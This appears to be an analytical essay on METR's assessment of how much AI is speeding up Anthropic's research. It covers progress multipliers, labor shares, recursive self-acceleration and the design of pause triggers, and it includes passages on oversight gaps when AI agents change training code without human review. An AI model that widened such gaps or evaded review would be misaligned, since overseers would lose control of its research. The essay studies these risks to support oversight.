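Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR still got more than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer them. Those models' scores are therefore Anthropic's own measurements, which METR analyzed but did not repeat.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, so most of the evidence METR found most informative remains secret. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. Bot Mutiny describes the table as covering key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One would want this information to calculate a progress multiplier.

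Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was free to make, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But the unpublished evidence may not be that decisive, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were still quite uncertain about it. Publishing it would let others check METR's interpretation, though they might well disagree with each other.

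Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. METR disclosed other pressures on its judgment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

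### What doubled

The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR made a narrower claim, that Anthropic was likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks, those with a clear standard of success, at around twice its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The comparison is with that 19-month average, not with the pace on a single date in 2025. (Cotra describes the earlier period as only twelve months long, but the other accounts agree that it began in March 2024.) METR is uncertain how far the result extends to messier real-world work.

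The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on it, 1.9 times as fast as before, so the old pace was about 15 points a year. METR and a commenter on LessWrong got different results by analyzing the same index in other ways:

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
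| METR's alternative choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4× |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-time jump | 1.63× |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within a chosen method. The choice of method matters even more, since the lowest estimate from METR's alternative methods shows hardly any acceleration. METR accounted for this in its overall judgment and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

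METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise in the index would reflect abilities the models already had. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores would be misleading and 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's pace.

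A single large jump can also look like an acceleration. Suppose a company usually gains 15 points a year, but one year it also introduces a bigger class of model worth an extra 10. It gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual gain, then goes back to 15 the year after. The Mythos models might have been such a jump, since Anthropic's largest models until then were in the Opus family. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at the released models could argue that Mythos was a step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

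METR could test this explanation because it also had scores for unreleased models, which it placed on the same timeline by the day each became available to most of Anthropic's staff. With these models included, the scores kept rising quickly after the first Mythos model, which a single jump can't explain. A jump can still explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. This is one person's reading of a published chart, but it is a reasonable alternative, and under it the lasting acceleration is less than a doubling.

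The unreleased models may also explain why Epoch AI's public index shows no acceleration in 2026, since Epoch AI can score only the models it can access. If Anthropic's unreleased models have been getting further ahead of its released ones, some of the speedup would appear in public scores late or never.

### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

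That is consistent with AI causing most of the acceleration now. A new training method might have started the acceleration and then run out of easy gains, while AI assistance kept improving and became the main cause. So reinforcement learning could have caused the break in Anthropic's trend in late 2025, as nostalgebraist suggests, and AI assistance could still be important by October 2026.

METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase over the old pace, so it has to be converted into a progress multiplier. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute used to triple three times in a given period, once from larger training runs and twice from better algorithms. Now it triples six times in a period of the same length. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so five of the six triplings must come from algorithms. If AI is responsible for 80% of the three extra triplings, it contributes 2.4 of them,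 and without AI there would have been 3.6 triplings in total. The progress multiplier is then 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.7, for aggregate progress and 5 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.9, for algorithmic progress.

So METR's central figures imply that Anthropic's pace has doubled but that AI has not doubled it. The aggregate multiplier could be quite different, given how unsure METR is of both numbers:

| Pace compared with before | If AI accounts for 60% of the speedup | 80% | 100% |
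|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2× | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the pace has to reach about 2.7 times its old level before the multiplier reaches 2. In August, Anthropic privately estimated a figure just below 2, which already compared its pace with what it would be without AI. On METR's numbers, the effect therefore appears slightly smaller than Anthropic had estimated months before, although the margins of error are so wide that the two estimates hardly conflict.

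Cotra works backward from the doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. She starts with an algorithmic multiplier of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so she squares this range to get a labor acceleration of 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because, after months of faster progress, Anthropic has used up more of the easy ideas and needs more labor to maintain the same pace.

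That last step is sound in principle, but nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. Without it, and with AI credited for only 80% of the speedup, Greenblatt's formula converts the algorithmic multiplier of 1.9 into a labor acceleration of about 3.3. With the lowest exponent he considers plausible, the acceleration would be about 9. So Cotra's figure of 10 is possible, but the evidence is also compatible with one a third as large.

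Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12x. Such reports have a poor record. In April, staff reported an uplift of 4x, while Greenblatt guessed it was 1.55x. If they are now exaggerating by the same ratio, the true figure would be between 4x and 5x.

Anthropic's April argument implied that when the pace doubled, staff would report a gain of about 40, ten times what they reported then. They now report 12, and METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, so Anthropic's threshold was probably too high, as Greenblatt argued. But he underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

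METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own, so most of the current speedup must come from AI helping people work faster. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that made them think AI could soon make such contributions on its own.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

By the first week of November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes the phrase from the filing for its stock market listing. It is an odd thing to be about to do, because Anthropic meets the threshold as soon as it expects a doubled rate of progress. A company that expects to expect a doubling soon is nearly there already. (On the other hand, companies fill such filings with things that may happen, since investors can sue them over risks they leave out.)

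METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on the same day as the larger assessment. In the review, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. It still agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two findings are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

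Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. Her summary of the test includes the historical baseline and requires that automation plausibly explain the speedup. METR's central estimates satisfy both conditions.

But her summary leaves out the counterfactual baseline, which is the pace Anthropic would manage now without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the current pace is only 1.7 times that baseline. People who accept all of METR's figures can therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October, depending on how strictly they read the policy.

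A developer meets the requirement if it expects the pace to reach 2.7 times its old level, even before that happens. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, the pace could well reach that level, but outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks.

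Anthropic nevertheless published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on November 9 without declaring the threshold met. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly, under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. He describes Anthropic's judgments about thresholds as ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a bit with each model, and then somebody has to decide. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he accepts Anthropic's judgment on biological threats. He disagrees about the acceleration threshold because METR had put the speedup at about 1.9, and possibly as high as 3, only days before.

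Anthropic could have defended its decision by pointing to the stricter baseline or by arguing that the speedup didn't come from Mythos 5.2. That defense became less important after its November 10 announcement, which rested on expectations about future models. Anthropic could now say that the company had met the threshold while its newest released model had not. The announcement addresses Mowshowitz's main complaint in practice, a day late, but leaves the decision about 5.2 looking like a technicality.

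Mowshowitz had predicted something like this after the August report, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed a threshold if it is obviously risky but technically falls short. He would prefer them to honor a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count.

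Events since then only partly fit his prediction. Anthropic narrowed the threshold on July 8, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed it. But that change matters only if the pace is no faster than in the past, and METR found a pace well above the past one, so the change doesn't affect whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. And in November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, though it could have used METR's numbers to argue that it was still below it.

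## Does a speedup track self-acceleration better than a labor share?

METR's central estimates imply that AI was making Anthropic's aggregate progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026. That speedup could level off, or it could keep growing because faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again. A trigger for slowing down should ideally respond early in the second case, so it matters whether a progress multiplier or a labor share better distinguishes the two cases.

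### When feedback becomes self-acceleration

In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR complained that "recursive self-improvement" has too many meanings. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people, or for faster-than-exponential growth. The researchers preferred to ask how strong the feedback is.

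Better AI speeds up research, but progress also uses up the easier ideas. Progress accelerates on its own only if each gain in capability raises the rate of research by more than the growing difficulty lowers it.

Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

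Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. This version of the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop it.

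Eth and Davidson summarize the difference with *r*, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. In the two examples, *r* is about 0.63 and 1.7. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and central estimates from 0.8 to 3.5 for four other kinds of software. Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1 for AI, but the estimates use the number of researchers as a crude measure of effort. Full automation could be dangerous even if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

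### How strong the feedback is now

The condition on *r* applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, more capable AI raises research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper the METR note introduces, therefore multiply three quantities, all in proportional terms:

feedback strength = returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency

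If the product is above 1, capabilities can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where one more point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With returns of 1, research effort has to grow by the same 15% to maintain the pace. The feedback is therefore self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by 15%. (On these numbers, tripling effective compute adds about 7 points. Two triplings a year would add 14, which is how fast the index has been rising.)

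They estimate that AI falls short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Even if staff are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggested, the gain is only 9% per point. That overstates the speedup in research, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a fourfold labor acceleration raises research effort about 2.14-fold, or about 5% per point.

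The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If the returns to research are 1.4, as in image recognition, the threshold falls to 11%. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it falls to about 7%. Of the 5% and 9% figures, only the 9% figure would already be above that. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't currently self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it soon will be self-sustaining.

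Anthropic's more recent numbers don't obviously show stronger feedback. Staff reported an uplift of 4 in March 2026 and, informally, about 12 in October. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's own capability index would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months. If its points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's, the reported uplift grew by about 7% per point. This estimate deserves little weight because such reports are so unreliable, but it shows that a doubled pace doesn't have to mean that the feedback has passed 1.

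### A steady 2 and a rising 1.5

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose its strength is 0.5, so that any gain from new chips or staff leads to half as much again through better AI. That extra half leads to another quarter, then an eighth, and so on, until the total is twice the original gain. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, a constant feedback strength *f* below 1 therefore leads in the long run to a constant multiplier for aggregate progress:

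multiplier = 1 / (1 − *f*)

| Feedback strength | Long-run multiplier for aggregate progress |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A multiplier that stays at 2 year after year is evidence against self-acceleration. It implies a feedback strength of about a half, and progress would gradually slow if staff and chips stopped growing.

A company's multiplier might rise from 1.3 to 1.5 to 1.8 at half-year intervals. If each value reflects the feedback at the time, the feedback's strength has grown from 0.23 to 0.33 to 0.44, and at that rate it would reach 1 in about two and a half more years. This company is still below a threshold of 2, but it has more reason to worry about self-acceleration than one that has stayed at 2. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

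The multiplier can rise even if the feedback never passes 1. It takes time to settle after the feedback gets stronger, so it can rise for a while and then level off. It can also jump when a much better model arrives, then fall back as researchers use up the ideas that the model made easy. Distinguishing these cases would take several measurements, preferably with the same method each time, because METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. If a method's bias is constant, it affects the trend less than the level.

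Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which uses a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the research gain an AI improvement could bring, times the fraction that survives testing, training and deployment, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next development cycle.

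In Burtsev's basic model, hiring staff or buying chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone doesn't show self-acceleration. Self-acceleration can also start slowly. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and half-year development cycles, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 10% every half year, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

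Weak feedback can still make advanced AI arrive much sooner. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by 22 years. These aren't forecasts, because the inputs are illustrative. But people who mainly worry about having too little time to react should care about the size of the multiplier, even if it is steady.

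One company's multiplier can also leave out feedback that runs through other companies. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's improvements through papers, products and people who change jobs. Neither is self-accelerating by itself, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. Feedback can also run through the wider economy when AI earns money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

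### How 90% can mean 10 or 1.2

A labor share doesn't appear to have these problems, because it only requires counting. But the same share is compatible with very different speedups.

Suppose an engineer used to spend ten days on a project. An AI now does nine days of that work correctly in minutes, and the rest still takes the engineer one day. AI has done 90% of the work, and the engineer is ten times as fast.

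Another engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day and still does. An AI now adds 900 lines a day of dashboards, plotting scripts and one-off checks, which together are worth as much as 20 of the engineer's lines. AI has again written 90% of the code, but the combined output is worth only 1.2 times as much as before.

If a whole company resembled the first engineer, Greenblatt's formula would give an aggregate progress multiplier of about 2.7, compared with 1.07 if it resembled the second. A company with a 90% share could therefore be well past Anthropic's doubling or far short of it.

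People who know the field disagree about which case is more realistic. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI systems wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader replied that such a small gain would require the quality of the company's merged code to have fallen a lot, and that they would be surprised by a gain below fourfold. The reader's argument works if AI mostly writes code that people would otherwise have written, but it is weaker if AI adds well-written code that nobody needed much.

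The share also depends on which code one counts. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many teams. Redwood Research thought the company-wide figure was about 50% for merged code, but closer to 90% for all useful code.

Anthropic has since published a more precise figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In May 2026, engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before they had agents. If Claude's share was exactly 80%, the other 20% was 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to merge in total. It seems unlikely that they were writing that much more by hand, so either the true share was well above 80% or some AI-written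 code was counted as human-written.

Either way, much of what Claude wrote was additional, so the 80% doesn't mean that it had taken over four fifths of the old work and made engineers five times as fast. Kwa used the eightfold output rather than the share to estimate an uplift of about 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers.

A labor share also cannot rise above 100%. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written code by hand for more than two months, so AI's share of his coding could not rise any further. But code output per person at Anthropic more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

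Counting discoveries instead of code wouldn't solve the problem. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can only reach the low branches. If the robot picks half of this year's apples, it hasn't doubled the harvest, because people would have picked many of those apples themselves.

### What a share is good for

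The main advantage of a labor share is that a company can count it now, without estimating how fast it would progress without AI. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speedup, and still gave a wide range. A company can calculate AI's share of merged code every week from its own records, and an auditor can check the count.

A low share can also rule out a large speedup. If AI does 30% of the work that people used to do, they still have to do the other 70%, so they can be at most about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). This assumes that AI doesn't help them with the remaining work or make valuable new work possible. Kwa thinks that the labor acceleration needed to double algorithmic progress "basically requires coding to be >90% automated". On that view, a company whose AI systems write half of its code can be fairly sure it is below the threshold. At 95%, it could be on either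 side and would need to look more closely.

Shares may also give earlier warning. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from almost nothing to over 80% in about fifteen months. During that time the public capability index showed no new acceleration, and METR didn't publish its estimate of Anthropic's speedup until November. But Chan and colleagues caution that many such measures lag because they show automation that has already happened. Tests of what models can do give earlier warning, but it is hard to predict from them how much research AI will take over.

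At least one proposed trigger uses a share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, suggests that governments revisit plans based on slow AI progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. This is a sensible use of a share, since being wrong would lead to little more than an unnecessary review. Someone would still have to decide how to count research and what "substantially" means. Sarma and colleagues themselves identify a speedup, the degree to which AI accelerates AI research, as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains.

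The other major argument for labor shares is that they are relevant to human oversight. Two companies could both have a multiplier of 1.5, one because AI helps people who read every change, the other because agents change the training code without human review. The multiplier would not show that the second company is in more danger of losing control of its research.

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code than people can review and by leaving researchers with less hands-on knowledge of their own systems. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. A high share of AI-written code therefore doesn't show that oversight is poor.

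More specific shares, such as the fraction of changes that no person has read, would be more useful here. Chan and colleagues propose recording how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects at each level of human review. They also suggest surveying staff about AI's role in major decisions and listing what AI systems may do without human approval. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. If people stop reviewing those changes, the company will have automated part of its oversight as well as its engineering, which the share of code written by AI wouldn't show.

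### Spending, time and headcount

Chan and colleagues rate the capital share (compute's percentage of AI research spending) as highly feasible, because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But it can rise without any automation, for example when chip prices do. The following example compares a company that doubles its budget for experiments and training with one that replaces half its staff with AI agents (amounts in millions of dollars):

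| | Before | Bigger training budget | Half the staff replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Running AI agents for research | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Experiments and training | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Capital share | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| Agents' share of spending | 10% | 6% | 17% |

The capital share rises almost equally in both cases, although only one involves automation. The agents' share of spending falls in one case and rises in the other. To calculate the agents' share, a company needs to know how it divides compute among activities, information most companies would want to keep confidential.

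The agents' share of spending is also directly relevant to self-acceleration. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the research effort gained per unit of capability equals this share times γ, which measures how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with more AI researchers. They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study. If γ is 0.3, the feedback becomes self-sustaining when running AI researchers takes up about half of research spending, but if γ is 0.15, it would not be self-sustaining even at 100% of spending.

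This is the strongest theoretical case for any labor share, but it relies on an old estimate of γ and on companies spending their money efficiently. The share can also fall when agents get cheaper to run, even if they do as much work. Nobody outside the companies knows its current value. OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but this implies only that it started at 1% or less.

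Time records are a less direct measure. Chan and colleagues would regard it as strong evidence of automation if researchers spent less time doing research and more time directing AI and checking its work. But the records can't show how good the checking is, because they would count a tired researcher skimming an agent's output the same as a careful one.

Headcount is a poor early signal. People often become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company may keep hiring until AI can do nearly everything. A fall in headcount could come very late, or early for an unrelated reason such as a lack of funding.

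All of these measures can change little at the most important moment, when AI takes over the last task that people do. Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks, and AI does nine of them almost instantly while people still choose the direction. The labor share is 90% and people are ten times as fast. If AI then learns to choose the direction too, the share rises by only ten points, but research no longer has to wait for people. How much faster it would go depends on how much compute limits it, which is disputed, and the two estimates in Whitfill and Wu support opposite conclusions.

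### Full substitution as a milestone

Waiting until AI can do all the research would avoid the problem of interpreting a partial share. Anthropic's policy includes this milestone, and Google DeepMind's has a version for single teams. The milestone makes theoretical sense because, from then on, the feedback no longer depends on how people and AI divide the work, and Forethought's condition on *r* applies directly.

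Full substitution isn't enough for self-acceleration, however. If *r* is below 1, research speeds up a lot when AI takes over and then gradually slows. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may be good at improving only some parts of model training. Code that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can get at most twice as efficient. Once AI has made that improvement, further progress depends on parts where AI may help less.

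Full substitution isn't necessary for self-acceleration either, since the feedback can pass 1 while people still do some of the work. It would probably also come too late to serve as a warning. Forethought expects progress to speed up considerably before AI can do everything, and companies to be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon afterwards. In February 2026, a simple forecasting model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its acceleration threshold.

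### Which measure is better for what

| Purpose | Better measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting self-acceleration | Multiplier, measured repeatedly | Its trend reflects whether feedback is getting stronger |
| Judging how much time there is to react | Multiplier for aggregate progress | It shows how much sooner AI brings new capabilities |
| Tracking progress after AI does most of the work | Multiplier | A share stops at 100% |
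| Measuring something now that others can check | Share | It needs no estimate of progress without AI |
| Ruling out a large speedup cheaply | Share | AI that does little of the work can't save much time |
| Early warning | Share, by a modest margin | AI can take over work before overall progress speeds up |
| Assessing human oversight | Share of review and decisions | The same speedup can come with close supervision or none |

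A speedup tracks self-acceleration better than a labor share does, but the advantage comes from its trend, and a threshold of 2 uses only its level. The agents' share of research spending could become a serious alternative if companies published it and someone measured γ properly. Both kinds of measure can be manipulated or delayed, though in different ways.

The labor share and the multiplier are most informative when they diverge. If AI does 95% of a developer's research tasks and the multiplier is still only 1.3, much of the automated work may contribute little to progress. Or the work may be valuable but held up by one thing that AI can't yet do, in which case progress could speed up sharply after a single improvement. The developer can't tell which is true from either number, so it would have to find out what its researchers are waiting for.

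## Using a measured speedup to trigger a pause

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A progress multiplier could serve as the trigger, but not as the condition for lifting the pause, because once development stops there is no pace left to measure. Lifting the pause would require another condition, such as a fixed date or a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic has set the latter as its standard for the delays it has promised.

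### Choosing the condition

A rising multiplier is better evidence of self-acceleration than a high one, but it takes longer to establish, since a single measurement can show that the multiplier is high. If a developer measures its multiplier every six months, a rule that requires three rises in a row can't trigger a pause until 18 months after the first measurement. A rule could use both criteria, for example by triggering a pause if the multiplier reaches 2, or if it reaches 1.5 and has risen since the last measurement.

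The measured speedup also depends on whose models are counted. Bot Mutiny reports that including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Tracking only the world's best model can miss a speedup at a company that is behind. A company that is a year behind the leader and moves twice as fast will take a year to catch up, and until then the frontier will show no speedup. Measuring each company separately would catch this, though it would also flag a company that had sped up only by copying others.

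The right baseline depends on the purpose of the pause. A historical baseline suits a pause meant to give people enough time to react, because it measures how fast capabilities arrive compared with the past, whatever the cause. If the concern is self-acceleration, the trigger needs a counterfactual baseline, which measures how much AI contributes. By METR's central figures for October 2026, Anthropic had reached a threshold of 2 against the historical baseline but not against the counterfactual one.

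A historical baseline also needs fixed dates. If a company compares each year only with the year before, the comparison will never show a doubling when the pace rises by 50% a year, even though the pace is 7.6 times as fast after five years.

How long a speedup must last depends on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year on a capability index and may now be gaining 28. It compares one new model with one old one, and each score has a margin of error of about 3.3 points at 90% confidence, like Claude Fable 5's. To limit false alarms to one in twenty and still catch nine out of ten real doublings, the new model must score about 8 points above the old trend. At the doubled rate, that takes seven months. Testing more models would shorten the wait, and any error that affects both scores equally would cancel out.

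The required degree of certainty can matter as much as the threshold itself. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose the threshold is 2 and later estimates are proportionally as uncertain. If someone must show that the whole interval is above 2 to trigger a pause, the central estimate has to reach about 2.5. If the developer must show that the whole interval is below 2 to avoid a pause, the pause begins once the central estimate passes about 1.4.

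It also matters who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, since Cotra and Anthropic disagreed in early November about whether the company had already crossed its own. Anthropic's policy gives the final judgment on risk to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

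### What waiting for proof costs

Suppose a developer's pace doubles on January 1, 2027, and its policy calls for a pause once it has confirmed a sustained doubling. Confirmation takes seven months, as in the example above. The company then takes a month to write its report, and an outside reviewer takes another 30 days, the target for reviewers in Anthropic's policy. The pause begins on October 1.

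The table shows how much progress the company makes in the meantime, measured in months of progress at its old pace. The speedup stays at 2 in one case and doubles every six months in the other.

| Date | Step | Progress if the speedup stays at 2 | Progress if it keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Pace doubles | 0 months | 0 months |
| August 1 | Company confirms the doubling | 14 months | 22 months |
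| September 1 | Company finishes its report | 16 months | 26 months |
| October 1 | Review ends and the pause begins | 18 months | 32 months |

If effective compute used to triple twice a year, it would grow about fivefold in those nine months at the old pace. It would grow 27-fold if progress stayed at twice that pace, and about 330-fold if the speedup kept growing. In the last case, the company is moving at almost six times its old pace when it stops. The delay is therefore most harmful if progress is self-accelerating, which is when a pause is most needed.

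Anthropic's record is a milder example. METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took just under four months to declare it met, on November 10. At twice the old pace, that is almost eight months of ordinary progress. The delay would have arisen even though Anthropic's policy sets no minimum duration and allows the company to act on expected progress.

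### The blind spot for compute

A threshold that counts only AI's contribution can miss a large speedup that comes partly from chips. In Kwa's example, which assumes eightfold growth in experiment compute and a researcher uplift of 3.52, research becomes 5.1 times as fast over the two years it takes AI's own contribution to reach a doubling. If uplift and compute had both grown steadily from 1, the speed of research would have doubled after about ten months, more than a year earlier. Eightfold growth over two years isn't an extreme assumption, since compute currently triples every year.

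The example covers algorithmic progress, but Anthropic's threshold is for aggregate progress. If algorithms supply two thirds of aggregate progress, AI has to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5 to reach the threshold. With the same growth in compute as in the example, research effort would grow to 6.4 times its starting level before that happened.

However, Kwa's figure doesn't account for diminishing returns. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort has to triple every year, or grow ninefold over two years, just to keep algorithmic progress steady. On those numbers, progress would slow with a 5.1-fold increase. So the blind spot is serious only if the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than this calibration implies.

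A second trigger based on the total pace of progress, whatever its cause, would cover the gap. Anthropic's 2025 test for roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute within a year was one example. A chip purchase alone could have set it off, which is a flaw when measuring AI's contribution but an advantage when measuring how much time people have to react. Training compute is also much easier to measure than researcher uplift.

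### Incentives and verification

A company that must pause when its measured speedup reaches 2 has an obvious incentive to find a lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. Because the result depends so much on the method, Anthropic or any other developer could get a low estimate without falsifying data. It could choose a method that gives a lower figure, credit more of the speedup to new staff and chips, or be slow to test its best unreleased models.

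Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. A large speedup impresses investors and recruits, and a company that is ahead might welcome an industry-wide pause that preserved its lead. A company and an outside evaluator could limit both temptations by agreeing on the method before anyone sees the results and having the evaluator apply it.

The evaluator would need the data that companies most want to keep secret. Although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. That may be enough for a trigger, because the public mainly needs a trustworthy yes or no, but everyone else would have to trust the evaluator.

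*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same kind of access employees have. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

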